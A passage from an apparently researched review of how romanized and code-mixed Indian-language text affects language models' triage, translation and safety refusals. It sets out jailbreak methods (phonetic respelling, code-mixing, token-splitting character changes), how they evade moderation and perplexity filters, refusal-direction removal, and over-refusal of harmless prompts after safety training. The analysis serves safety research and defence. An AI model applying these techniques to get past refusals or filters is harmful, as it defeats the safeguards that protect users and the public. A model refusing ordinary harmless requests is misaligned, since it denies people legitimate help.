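The model had understood the patient's message in about 299 (46%) of the 657 cases it labeled wrongly. In Hindi, most errors came from choosing the wrong label for a message the model had understood, while in Telugu and Kannada most came from misunderstanding the message.

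One HealthBench prompt describes a patient with stomach pain and fever three days after colon surgery. Qwen correctly listed the surgery, pain and fever from the romanized Hindi version and called them red flags. It then chose the middle label, "conditionally emergent", because the message didn't include the severity of the symptoms. The physicians had rated the case as an emergency.

Models also make bad decisions about native-script text they understand, so the table alone doesn't show that romanization caused these errors. A more informative comparison covers 1,527 pairs of HealthBench prompts in which Qwen understood both versions. The F1 score was 74.8 in native script and 70.9 in romanized text, compared with 74.7 in English. A gap of about 4 points between the two scripts remained after the researchers excluded the clear misreadings.

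They attribute this remaining gap entirely to script. But their check accepted reasoning that missed or slightly distorted secondary details, and such a detail could decide whether a case is urgent. The gap also varied widely by language, from 11.2 points in Kannada and 8.9 in Marathi to 2.0 in Hindi and 1.0 in Telugu, while Punjabi scored slightly higher when romanized. Partial misreading could explain the large gap in Kannada, since Qwen read romanized Kannada poorly, but it read romanized Telugu about as poorly and the gap there was very small.

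The triage results suggest that romanization can impair a model's decision even when the model understands most of the message. The weak-signal explanation of failed refusals describes a similar problem, in which a model detects harm but still answers, so the triage results make that explanation more plausible.

Triage differs from refusal because the triage prompt gives the model rules to apply, whereas refusal usually depends on what the model learned in safety training. The triage models could also call a message too vague, and much of the drop in performance on romanized text came from their doing so. The reasoning a model writes may also not reflect how it reached its decision. Khullar and colleagues tested no harmful requests and leave open whether the pattern holds outside health care.

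Models also labeled romanized messages less consistently. Four strong models all agreed on the label for 56.8% of romanized messages, compared with 66.5% of native-script ones. When the researchers varied the temperature, which controls how random the output is, Qwen3-32B changed its label more often for romanized text. If refusals behave the same way, testing each prompt only once is less reliable for romanized text than for native script.

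### Bengali dialects in Latin letters

Translation requires more exact reading than triage. *5-DIALECTS-BN* (Jawad, Jim and colleagues, 2026) compiled 6,000 sentences in five regional dialects of Bengali, each written in both Bengali script and Latin letters. It tested seven models on translating about 600 sentences, some of them in standard Bengali, into English. The table gives results for four of the models when the prompt contained no worked examples. The translation score measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

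| Model | Translation, Bengali script | Translation, romanized | Tokens per character, Bengali script | Tokens per character, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.5 | 26.9 | 1.250 | 0.397 |
| Mistral 7B | 16.2 | 7.8 | 1.145 | 0.424 |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.4 | 26.4 | 0.504 | 0.365 |
| Gemma 4 4B | 31.9 | 21.1 | 0.395 | 0.363 |

Llama's score fell by 15.6 points on romanized text, even though a romanized sentence took about a third as many tokens as the same sentence in Bengali script. Gemma's score fell by 10.8 points, although the two versions took about the same number of tokens. Longer input therefore can't explain why romanized text was harder. Claude Haiku 4.5's score also fell sharply, from 38.0 to 24.6, while Gemini 3 Flash's fell only from 46.4 to 40.1.

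Husain and colleagues had found that the older Llama 2 translated native and romanized text about equally well. Newer models may have improved more in native scripts than in romanized text, but the two studies' results could also differ because they used different languages and romanization methods.

Jawad and colleagues also had the models classify each sentence as subjective or objective, and romanization hurt performance less on this task. Llama's F1 score fell from 70.6 to 67.0 and Gemini's from 69.6 to 67.0. A model can apparently miss much of a sentence's wording and still judge roughly what kind of sentence it is. If detecting harm is a similarly rough judgment, models could still refuse some harmful requests that they understand poorly. But distinguishing opinions from facts may be a poor guide to detecting harm, and GPT-4o mini scored only about 54 in either script, little better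 than chance.

Earlier research on romanized Bengali also dealt with classification. In 2025, Haider and colleagues released BanTH, a dataset for detecting hate speech in transliterated Bengali. Jawad and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Ahmed and colleagues, in which fine-tuned language models classified transliterated Bengali, Hindi and Arabic only slightly better than a method based on word counts.

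Without worked examples, the share of completely wrong translations rose from 29.1% in Bengali script to 40.0% in romanized text. A wrong translation can still be fluent. In one published example, a model fine-tuned on romanized text translated "Which place do you prefer for curd?" as "How is the sea in the morning?"

### Three romanization schemes

The romanized text in these tests follows Avro, a convention for typing Bengali in Latin letters. Jawad and colleagues repeated the translation test with ITRANS and ISO 15919 to see whether the scheme mattered. The table uses a different score, chrF++, which counts shared sequences of characters and words.

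| Model | Bengali script | Avro | ITRANS | ISO 15919 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.22 | 57.59 | 53.30 | 57.98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.22 | 43.20 | 28.53 | 30.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.97 | 23.01 | 14.78 | 16.90 |

All three schemes lowered every model's score. The researchers say Avro lowered scores the least, which is true for two of the models, but Gemini scored slightly higher with ISO 15919.

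They blame the penalty mainly on lost information. The version of Avro they used merges some Bengali letters, writing two vowels as *a* and more than one nasal consonant as *n*. However, GPT-4o mini and Mistral did far worse with ITRANS and ISO 15919, which keep such letters apart, than with Avro. Unfamiliar spelling is a better explanation, since people rarely write Bengali with the capitals of ITRANS or the accents of ISO 15919. This also makes it more likely that ITRANS exaggerated the script effect that Nawal and colleagues found for Hindi.

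Some other results in the paper look unreliable. After fine-tuning, the average translation scores of all four open models were exactly 12.0 points lower for romanized text. All 18 results for individual varieties of Bengali from three of those models were also exactly 12.0 points lower. Independent measurements would not match this closely. The paper's statistical link between token counts and the script gap relies on the same fine-tuned models, so it is doubtful too.

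When prompted to reason step by step, five of the seven models had better translation results with romanized text than with Bengali script. These results may not measure reading at all, because the paper's appendix describes the romanized results as a test of writing romanized text.

### Converting text back to native script

Two studies tested whether converting romanized text back to native script before the model sees it helps, as it should if models read native script better. They reached opposite results. In the next table, the first two rows are F1 scores for triage and the last two are chrF++ scores for translation.

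| Study | Model | Converter | Native script | Romanized | Converted back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khullar and colleagues | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 78.5 | 75.9 | 80.1 |
| Khullar and colleagues | Qwen3 80B | GPT-4o | 78.2 | 70.5 | 78.0 |
| Jawad and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | Fixed letter rules | 62.13 | 57.81 | 55.57 |
| Jawad and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Fixed letter rules | 29.35 | 23.17 | 22.52 |

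In the triage study, converting the romanized messages to native script closed essentially the whole gap. GPT-4o scored higher on the converted messages than on those originally written in native script, which is possible because the two sets contained different messages. Translating the romanized messages into English also helped, but slightly less. In the Bengali study, however, the converted text led to worse translations than the romanized text.

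The converters probably explain much of this conflict. Jawad and colleagues replaced each Latin spelling with a fixed Bengali letter, so their program couldn't use the surrounding words to decide which vowel an *a* stood for. Its character error rate was 14% to 21%, and only 2% to 14% of the sentences matched the original exactly. The models then had to translate misspelled Bengali. GPT-4o can choose letters that form a sensible word. It may also have corrected users' spelling and expanded abbreviations such as *ky ni*, which would explain some of the gain.

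Jawad and colleagues conclude that romanization irreversibly destroys information, but their test shows only that fixed rules can't recover it. Their own annotators entered romanized sentences into software that converted them to Bengali script, then corrected the mistakes by hand. Someone who knew the dialect could therefore often recover the missing distinctions.

The tasks also differ, since a wrong word that would lower a translation score won't necessarily change a triage label. Regional Bengali may also be harder to convert than Hindi, because language models are trained on less of it and might replace dialect words with standard ones. Researchers would need to run both converters on the same sentences to settle the matter.

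Converting messages to native script may also make a model miss more emergencies. Khullar and colleagues tested a prompt that told the model to rewrite each message in clean native script and then reason step by step. On romanized messages, this raised GPT-4o's F1 score from 75.9 to 77.7, but the share of emergencies it detected fell from 64.3% to 51.7%. Qwen3 80B's detection rate rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.3%. GPT-4o also detected fewer emergencies among messages already in native script (53.9%, down from 60.6%), so the step-by-step reasoning may have contributed more to the drop than the conversion did. The researchers don't report how conversion alone affected emergency detection.

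They got better results by using this prompt only on messages the model had first called too vague. With GPT-4o, the F1 score on romanized messages rose to 82.5 and the share of emergencies detected rose to 69.3%. This design could hardly have lowered detection, because any emergency among the vague messages already counted as missed.

A similar method might help with harmful requests. Al Ghanim and colleagues greatly reduced GPT-4's unsafe answers by telling it to translate transliterated Arabic before responding. But converting only the prompts a model finds unclear would miss the ones it confidently misreads.

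### Writing romanized text

Models can also fail when they write romanized text. *The Invisible Gap* gave four models 142 English questions and answers to rewrite in romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. Gemini 2.5 Flash included non-Latin characters in 24 of the Telugu answers, 19 of the Kannada ones and 8 of the Hindi ones. Qwen3.5-35B returned the English text unchanged for 16 Telugu answers, 19 Kannada ones and 3 Hindi ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made few such errors.

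Three native speakers, one each for Hindi, Telugu and Kannada, rated 72 answers for qualities such as naturalness and grammar, with a maximum score of 12. GPT-5.5 averaged 10.73, Claude 9.30, Gemini 8.91 and Qwen 4.48. Qwen averaged 8.28 in Hindi, 4.07 in Telugu and 2.86 in Kannada. The researchers deliberately included many failed answers, so these averages don't represent typical output. But Qwen's gap between Hindi and the other two languages matches the triage results, where Qwen3-32B understood romanized Hindi much better than romanized Telugu or Kannada. Hindi also has the most romanized text online of the three, so a shortage of training text in Telugu and Kannada could explain both patterns.

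Automatic scores missed many of these problems. One standard measure of similarity in meaning gave a perfect score to Qwen's Telugu answers that just copied the English, but averaged only 0.67 for its genuine romanized Telugu. Claude Opus 4.8's scores differed from the native speakers' by about 4 points out of 12. These scores cover only writing quality, but a model that misjudges romanized writing this badly may also misjudge whether a romanized answer is harmful.

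## Tokenization and phonetic spelling in Hindi-English prompts

People who write Hindi in Roman letters vary the spelling of both the Hindi words and the English words they mix in. *MIPE* (2021), a paper on scoring code-mixed text, lists *connect*, *connekt* and *kanekt* as Hinglish spellings of the same word.

Readers can recognize a phonetically spelled word by saying it aloud, but a tokenizer splits each spelling into different tokens. Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, tested whether such spellings weaken refusals. They found a large effect in two models that still understood the requests. They attribute this to the tokenizer, but the evidence for the effect is stronger than the evidence for that explanation.

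### Three versions of 460 requests

Aswal and Jaiswal took 20 harmful requests from each of 23 categories in three public test sets and wrote each request in three forms. The English form recasts the request as a hypothetical scenario. The code-mixed form puts the scenario into romanized Hindi with some English words in their usual spelling. The respelled form changes how key words are spelled but keeps their sound, such as *dezain* for *design*. They respelled the words by hand, changing about 4.5 tokens, or 11% of each prompt.

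The last step sometimes changes more than spelling. In one published example, it also replaces *use* with the Hindi *upyog* and *specific* with *vishisht*, and translates one of the sensitive words instead of respelling it.

Four chat models answered every prompt at six temperatures, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the four, judged whether each answer was harmful. The success rate is the share of answers it judged harmful. It also compared each answer with the English version of the request to decide whether the answer was relevant:

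relevance = relevant answers ÷ (relevant answers + irrelevant answers)

Refusals don't count in the relevance score. The table gives both scores for prompts without any added jailbreak template.

| Model | Success: English | Code-mixed | Respelled | Relevance: English | Code-mixed | Respelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
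| Gemma 1.1 7B | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

For GPT-4o-mini and Llama, code-mixing and respelling each raised the success rate, and the 95% confidence intervals for the English, code-mixed and respelled prompts don't overlap. Gemma became more compliant with code-mixing but less compliant with respelling, which also made its answers much less relevant. Mistral already gave harmful answers to two thirds of the English prompts, so it had less room to get worse.

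The relevance scores are evidence that the models didn't merely misunderstand the prompts. In the 2024 study by Al Ghanim and colleagues, GPT-4 misread most of the Arabizi prompts with digits. Here, only about 1% of GPT-4o-mini's non-refusals were off-topic. Even if all of those were harmful, at least 49% of its answers to the respelled prompts were both harmful and relevant. The same calculation gives minimums of 58% for Llama and 20% for Gemma, so many of Gemma's harmful answers could have been to something the user didn't ask.

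Volunteers checked the judge's harm labels but not its relevance scores. They labeled 1,380 of GPT-4o-mini's answers to English prompts and 1,380 of Gemma's answers to respelled ones. Their labels matched the judge's well, with intraclass correlations of 0.86 and 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the main result comes from GPT-4o-mini's and Llama's answers to respelled prompts, which the volunteers did not see. Still, the judge would have to be wrong very often for misunderstanding to explain that result.

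A comparison with an older method, which mixes words from many languages in their own scripts, suggests that the relevance score detects confusion. GPT-4o-mini's relevance on those prompts was only 0.56, even with the same hypothetical framing. Without that framing, the older method's success rate on GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.23 to 0.10. All three forms in the main experiment use the framing, so it can't explain the differences between them, but it probably raised every rate.

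Adding known jailbreak templates made the respelled prompts less successful against the two better-protected models. The prompts' success rate fell to 0.18 or lower on GPT-4o-mini and 0.21 or lower on Llama, perhaps because safety training had covered similar templates.

### Filters and image generators

OpenAI's moderation service, a separate safety filter, flagged about 61% of the English prompts and 7.39% (34 of 460) of the respelled ones. Aswal and Jaiswal don't give a figure for the code-mixed prompts, so the drop could come from the Hindi, the spelling or both. They also don't report how often the service flagged harmless prompts in either form.

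They considered a second defense that blocks text with high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts it. Using GPT-2, an older, mainly English model, they found an average perplexity of 420 for the harmful respelled prompts and 440 for harmless prompts in the same style. The English versions scored 23 and 26. A threshold low enough to block the harmful respelled prompts would therefore also block ordinary Hindi-English messages.

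The researchers also tested requests for harmful images. Across five categories, these requests succeeded on GPT-4o-mini an average of 22% of the time in English, 32% with code-mixing and 67% with respelling. The rates for Google's Nano Banana Pro, the newest system in the study, were 43%, 51% and 67%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the rates were lower with code-mixing (21%) and respelling (26%) than in English (32%).

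Gemini 2.5 refused 34 of 110 prompts in English, 27 with code-mixing and 23 with respelling. A separate content filter made up for the drop by blocking 39, 58 and 53 prompts respectively. Aswal and Jaiswal say this filter screens the model's output. A filter that examines the finished image doesn't depend on how the user spelled the request, which may be why it held up better than the moderation service.

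### Attribution to split words

Aswal and Jaiswal offer a version of the familiar-strings explanation based on the tokenizer. A common word such as *design* often has its own token, while *dezain* may be split into fragments such as *de* and *zain*. These fragments look harmless, so they might not trigger a refusal even when the model infers the word from context.

To test this on Llama 3 8B, they used attribution, a family of methods that estimate how much each part of the input contributes to an output. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline input and moves toward the real one in small steps. At each step it measures how sensitive the output is to each input value. For input value *i*:

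attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here *x* is the real input, *b* is the baseline, α runs from 0 to 1, and *F* is the model's score for a chosen output. The inputs' attributions add up to F(x) − F(b), the total change in the score. Aswal and Jaiswal chose a refusal as the output, so a token with a high attribution pushed the model toward refusing.

In English and ordinary code-mixed prompts, the sensitive words had high attributions from the input through the eighth of the model's 32 layers. After respelling, the attributions of their fragments were much lower. This fits the explanation, but it is only a correlation. The researchers also chose prompts for which code-mixing rarely succeeded and respelling usually did, so the analysis doesn't show how common the pattern is. Nor does it explain why code-mixing alone raised Llama's success rate from 0.06 to 0.34. In the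 published example, one of the sensitive words was also translated into Hindi, so part of the drop may be due to translation rather than spelling.

A stricter test would change the tokens without changing the letters. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) did this and found that unusual token splits can preserve a request's meaning and still evade safety training. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that chat models handle text surprisingly well even when it is split in ways they never saw in training. These results make the tokenizer explanation plausible, but neither shows how much of the effect of Hindi-English respelling comes from the split. That share may vary by language, since *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that models handle unusual splits better in some languages than in others.

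### Where the representations part

Aswal and Jaiswal next trained a probe at each layer of Llama to distinguish harmful from harmless English prompts, then applied it unchanged to respelled prompts. On English prompts, the probes were about 99% accurate at every layer. On respelled prompts, accuracy was about 50% at the input, which is no better than guessing, and about 99% in layers 7 to 17. Accuracy fell back to about 50% in layers 24 to 32.

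The researchers conclude that the model represents harm in much the same way for both spellings up to layer 17, after which the representations diverge. The similarity in the middle layers would explain why the model understands the phonetically spelled prompts, and the divergence in the later layers would explain why it fails to refuse them.

However, the probes may have detected differences in topic or style rather than harm. The harmful prompts came from safety test sets, while the harmless ones came from Dolly, a general instruction dataset. A probe could separate the two by topic, and 99% accuracy at the input layer suggests that vocabulary alone was enough in English. The researchers also wrote the harmful respelled prompts by hand but generated the harmless ones with a fine-tuned model, which could have left differences in style.

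The fall in the later layers could mean that the harm signal disappeared, or that it moved to a direction that a probe trained on English couldn't read. Training new probes on respelled prompts would distinguish these possibilities. Testing the English probes on code-mixed prompts in standard spelling would show how much of the divergence comes from Hindi.

### Training for matching outputs

To test the cause directly, Aswal and Jaiswal froze Llama up to layer 17 and trained the later layers to treat each respelled prompt like its English counterpart. They combined two training objectives:

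L = αL_align + βL_distill

The first term, L_align, is smaller when the internal activations for the two versions point in the same direction. The second, L_distill, is smaller when the model predicts the same next tokens for both. L_distill is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The original model's English predictions served as the target, so training needed no newly written refusals.

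A test of the result used 521 AdvBench prompts that software had converted to the respelled form. The software sometimes distorted words too much, but the untrained model's relevance remained high.

| Training | Success rate | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Matching activations only | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Matching outputs only | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Both | 0.22 | 0.91 |

Matching the outputs cut harmful answers by more than half. Matching only the activations restored the probes' accuracy, but it barely reduced harmful answers and badly damaged relevance. The model can therefore continue to comply with harmful prompts even when a probe can again separate them properly from harmless ones. This weakens the case that the divergence measured with the probes caused the failed refusals.

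The output-matching result supports a narrower causal claim. Because the researchers changed only the later layers, the frozen layers must already have carried enough information to identify many harmful prompts, and retraining the later ones was enough to restore many refusals. The result doesn't show whether the original problem was unfamiliar tokens, Hindi words or informal style, since this training would probably help in each case. It also doesn't show that layer 17 is a special boundary, because the paper doesn't compare other freezing points.

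It's also unclear whether the repaired model became too cautious, because the paper doesn't report refusals of harmless prompts after training. The relevance score leaves out refusals, so a model could refuse many harmless Hindi-English requests and still score 0.91.

Mamta, Ahmad and Ekbal (2023), in *Elevating Code-mixed Text Handling through Auditory Information of Words*, tried a different fix on older classifiers, which label text instead of answering it. They gave the classifiers a sound code beside each word. The code keeps the first letter, drops vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, so *acha* and *achha*, two spellings of the Hindi for "okay", both become A200. With these codes, the classifiers lost less accuracy when an attacker respelled words. But some unrelated words share a code, such as Hindi *yar* ("friend") and English *year*, so the model has to use context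 to distinguish them.

### Tests of the tokenizer explanation in English

English prompts let researchers study split words without also changing the language. In *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, Li, Wu and Liu (2026) searched for small character changes that weakened refusals in five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They measured whether each model was more likely to begin its answer with a word such as "Sorry" or a word such as "Sure".

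The changes made a model favor answering 80% to 100% of the prompts it had initially been inclined to refuse. Of 167 resulting answers, 48% were at least partly harmful. The search selected the most effective changes, so these figures don't measure how often an ordinary typo would prevent a refusal.

The controls suggest that splitting important words matters more than unusual tokens in general. Nearly every character change altered the tokens, but only 13% to 25% noticeably affected the preference for refusing. Changing safety-related words bypassed refusals more often than changing neutral words in all six models tested this way, although a judge found more harmful answers in only four. In one model, changes that added tokens but left the sensitive words whole had less than half the effect of changes that split them.

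Li and colleagues also searched 30,000 examples from three public safety-training datasets and found no deliberately fragmented prompts. This supports the idea that refusal training rarely covers such text, although the developers of the tested models may have used other data. Shown fragmented words on their own, the models identified only 30% to 60% of them. Some failures could therefore come from misreading the words, though full sentences would make misreading less likely.

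When they trained Gemma 3 4B on altered harmful prompts paired with refusals, the attack success rate fell from 14% to 1.5%, but the model's refusals of harmless prompts rose from 6% to 67%. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers avoided this increase in refusals but didn't reliably reduce harmful answers. Aswal and Jaiswal's repair uses a different objective and may be more selective, but it also needs to be tested on harmless prompts.

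### Code-mixing with standard spelling

Code-mixing can weaken refusals even without respelling. *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) compared English prompts with versions that mixed English into each of ten languages. About 60% of each mixed prompt was in the other language, which also supplied the grammar. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged harmful for prompts about widely recognized harms.

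| Model | Ten-language average: English | Mixed | Hindi set: English | Mixed | German set: English | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4B | 9.2 | 67.6 | 5.4 | 74.2 | 8.1 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8 | 49.1 | 39.2 | 65.3 | 16.2 | 57.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.2 | 72.1 | 18.9 | 73.1 | 18.9 | 69.6 |

Mixing German with English raised the rate of harmful answers by 41 to 76 percentage points. Both languages use Latin letters, so a change of script can't be the general cause. The exact increases are less certain because the English and mixed-language percentages may be based on different numbers of answers. Every English percentage matches a whole number of answers out of 74, but many of the mixed-language ones don't.

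Banerjee and colleagues attribute the failures to interference between languages. They also used integrated gradients to rank the words in each prompt by attribution. When a model answered safely in English but harmfully in the mixed version, sensitive words dropped in rank. Their ranks changed little when both answers were safe or both were harmful.

This evidence is weaker in one respect than the attribution analysis by Aswal and Jaiswal, which measured each word's contribution to the same refusal in every version. Banerjee and colleagues measured each word's contribution to whatever the model wrote, which was a safe answer in one case and a harmful one in the other. The change in rank could therefore be a result of the different answers rather than their cause.

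Banerjee and colleagues then translated only selected words in an English question. With full mixing in Bengali, Mistral had given harmful answers 64% of the time. Translating only the most toxic word produced harmful answers 28% of the time, and translating the two most toxic words, 18%. Across languages, translating less toxic words produced them about 65% of the time on average, compared with 72% for full mixing. The researchers conclude that the surrounding context matters more than the toxic words.

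That conflicts with the idea that refusals fail because a few sensitive words lose their familiar tokens. Both results could be right if the model misunderstood some of the translated words, since isolated Bengali words are probably harder to recognize than respelled English ones. In one published answer, Mistral apparently confused *bhoy*, Bengali for "fear", with *bhajan*, a devotional song. If a model misunderstands the most toxic word, its answer may contain nothing harmful and count as safe even though the model didn't refuse. Banerjee and colleagues didn't count misunderstandings separately, so their results can't show whether this explains the conflict.

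### Language, script and misspelling

Neither code-mixing study isolates the effect of Latin letters. Aswal and Jaiswal's English and code-mixed prompts are both written in Latin letters, so the first step in their experiment changes the language but not the script. They had no Devanagari version of the prompts and no English version with respelled words.

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) supplies part of what is missing by testing 440 unsafe instructions in English, with and without misspellings, and in translation into several languages. Both studies tested Llama 3 8B, and the table shows how much each change raised its rate of harmful answers.

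| Change to the prompt | Study | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling English | Xie and colleagues | 8 |
| Translating English into Marathi | Xie and colleagues | 27 |
| Rewriting English as romanized Hindi-English | Aswal and Jaiswal | 28 |
| Respelling key words in the Hindi-English version | Aswal and Jaiswal | 28 |

Marathi, like Hindi, normally uses Devanagari, so switching from English raised the rate about as much with native script as with Latin letters. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts, judges and languages. Misspelling English had a much smaller effect on this model, and changed the rate by −2 to 12 points across all eight models. The gap suggests that phonetic spelling raises the rate more when the rest of the prompt is not in English, though those misspellings may have been milder than respelling every key word.

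Moving a prompt out of English may also matter more than mixing languages. The code-mixed prompts that barely changed compliance in BanglaShield started from Bengali, while the two studies that found large effects from mixing started from English. In BanglaShield, romanization alone did raise compliance somewhat in models that still understood the text.

To separate all three influences, researchers could write the same requests in Devanagari Hindi, consistently romanized Hindi and phonetically respelled Hindi, with standard and misspelled English versions for comparison. They would need to use the same words in the romanized and respelled versions, which Aswal and Jaiswal didn't always do.

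The size of these effects in current chatbots is unknown. The four text models that Aswal and Jaiswal tested date from 2024. Three have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and OpenAI hasn't published the size of the fourth, GPT-4o-mini. Respelling also affected Nano Banana Pro, a newer image generator, but that result doesn't show how its underlying model, Gemini 3 Pro, answers text requests. Many newer models reason before answering, which may help them recognize altered words. When Li and colleagues turned on reasoning in Qwen3 4B, the number of altered English prompts that succeeded fell from 11 of 200 (5.5%) to 3 (1.5%).

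## Meaning, harm and refusal inside the model

A model may refuse a harmful request in native script but answer the same request when it is written in Latin letters. Researchers can read and alter the model's activations to find out whether it failed to understand the words, failed to detect the harm, or detected the harm and answered anyway. Outside researchers can do this only with models whose weights are public, and nearly all the evidence comes from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

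### Word meaning in both scripts

*RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) studies how language models process words from languages with non-Latin scripts. One of its methods, the logit lens, shows which token a model would produce if it stopped partway through its computation.

At each token position, a model holds a list of numbers, *h*, which every layer updates. After the last layer, the model multiplies *h* by a matrix *U* to give each token in its vocabulary a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Because *h* has the same length throughout, the same calculation works after any earlier layer *j*:

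pⱼ = softmax(U hⱼ)

When Llama 2 7B translated the French *porte* ("door") into the Hindi दरवाजा (*darwaza*), the lens showed Latin fragments such as *w* and *aza* between layers 20 and 29, before the Devanagari appeared. Saji and colleagues call this latent romanization.

The researchers measured latent romanization in Gemma 2 9B with more than 100 words per language, counting a romanized token whenever the lens gave it a probability above 0.1 in one of the last ten layers. It occurred in Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian, but not in Chinese. They also saw it when they inspected examples in five other languages, including Arabic and Greek.

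The effect was modest. Just before the model wrote the first token of a word, romanized tokens appeared in at most about 1% of cases at any given layer. For the last token, the figure reached about 20% in most languages. The lens also works poorly when a tokenizer splits native-script characters into bytes, because a single byte isn't a readable letter.

Latent romanization concerns words the model is about to write, so it reveals little about how the model reads a request typed in Latin letters. Saji and colleagues tested reading with activation patching, which copies activations from one prompt into another. For example, one prompt might ask the model to translate "elephant" into Italian, and another to translate the French word for "sun" into Hindi. The researchers run the first prompt and save the activations at the last token of "elephant", from a chosen layer onward. They then run the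 second prompt, replacing the activations at the last token of the French word with the saved ones. If the model writes the Hindi word for "elephant", the copied activations must have carried that concept.

To compare scripts, they took saved activations from Hindi words, once in Devanagari and once romanized with IndicXlit, and inserted them into a prompt for translating Malayalam into Italian. Across 200 examples, Gemma 2 9B was about equally likely to write the Hindi word's meaning in Italian with either script. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of results was below 0.01, so they were almost identical. Averaging the activations over five Indian languages gave the same result.

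Saji and colleagues conclude that the model understands romanized text about as well as native script. This conclusion goes further than their test, which used single, simple words and gave the model five worked examples in each prompt. The test's averages could also hide individual words that the model recognized in only one script. Jawad and colleagues found that several models translated whole sentences of regional Bengali much worse when the text was romanized.

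The test also doesn't measure whether a model recognizes harm, which usually depends on the whole request. A model could represent every noun and verb identically in both scripts and still not detect that a romanized request is dangerous. But the result makes it less likely that Latin letters themselves prevent a model from recovering the meaning of a common word.

### A direction for refusal

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* examined the step from a request to a refusal. The researchers ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts in a given language through a model and averaged the activations for each group. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of one:

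r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

r̂ = r / ‖r‖

They calculated this difference at every layer, using the formatting markers that follow the user's text, and kept the version whose removal reduced refusals most. To remove it, they subtracted the part of each activation *x* that lay along the direction. To strengthen refusal, they added a multiple α of the direction at one layer:

removal: x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x)

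addition: x′ = x + αr̂

The test used 572 harmful prompts in each of 14 languages. Removing the refusal direction calculated from English made every model comply more often in every language. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, removing a direction calculated from German, Chinese or Thai had much the same effect, with compliance near or above 90% in most languages. Adding the English direction reduced Gemma's compliance to 0% in most languages. In Yoruba, Gemma complied with 57% of the prompts before either change, 87% after the English direction was removed and 28% after it was added.

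The languages use seven writing systems, so the mechanism that produces refusals doesn't seem to be tied to one script. The directions may match closely partly because the researchers first discarded harmful prompts that a model was not inclined to refuse, so each language's direction came from prompts for which refusal already worked. The prompts were also ordinary translations in each language's usual script. Romanized prompts probably rely on the same direction, but the experiment doesn't show how strongly they activate it.

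The researchers attribute failures outside English to poorer separation between harmful and harmless prompts. They measured it with the silhouette score, which compares a prompt's average distance from its own group, *a*, with its average distance from the other group, *b*:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

An average score near 1 means the two groups are distinct, and one near 0 means they overlap. The table lists this score next to the percentage of harmful prompts each model complied with before its activations were changed.

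| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: complied | Separation | Qwen2.5 7B: complied | Separation | Gemma 2 9B: complied | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 0.50 | 9.6 | 0.39 | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5 | 0.22 | 13.5 | 0.24 | 1.4 | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 0.23 | 14.9 | 0.20 | 3.1 | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 0.24 | 21.0 | 0.21 | 4.5 | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 0.32 | 74.0 | 0.29 | 56.6 | 0.23 |

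English has the clearest separation in all three models, but the scores for the other languages don't depend consistently on script. In Llama, German scores slightly worse than Chinese and Thai, although it uses Latin letters. The scores also predict compliance poorly. Yoruba has the best separation outside English in both Llama and Qwen, but both models complied with most of the harmful Yoruba prompts. The researchers explain that these prompts form a tight cluster that still lies close to the harmless ones.

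### A harm signal that is too weak

A more direct measure is how far a prompt's activations extend along the refusal direction, r̂ · x. An invented example with two activation values, where a real model has thousands, shows how a model could register harm and still answer. Suppose harmful prompts average (4, 5) and harmless ones (1, 1). Then:

r = (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4)

‖r‖ = 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8)

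Suppose also that the model refuses whenever the signal r̂ · x reaches 3.

| Invented prompt | Activations | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, native script | (3, 4) | 5.0 | Refuses |
| Harmful, romanized | (2, 1.5) | 2.4 | Answers |
| Harmless, romanized | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | Answers |

A probe with a cutoff of 1.7 would correctly separate the two romanized prompts, but the harmful prompt's signal is below the model's refusal threshold. Adding r̂ once would raise the harmful prompt's signal to 3.4 and the harmless one's to 2.0, so the model would refuse only the harmful request.

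If the model had instead failed to understand the harmful request, the signal for that request might have been 1.1, almost the same as for the harmless one. An increase of 2 would then make the model refuse both. Strengthening the signal therefore helps only if the model already distinguishes harmful from harmless requests to some extent.

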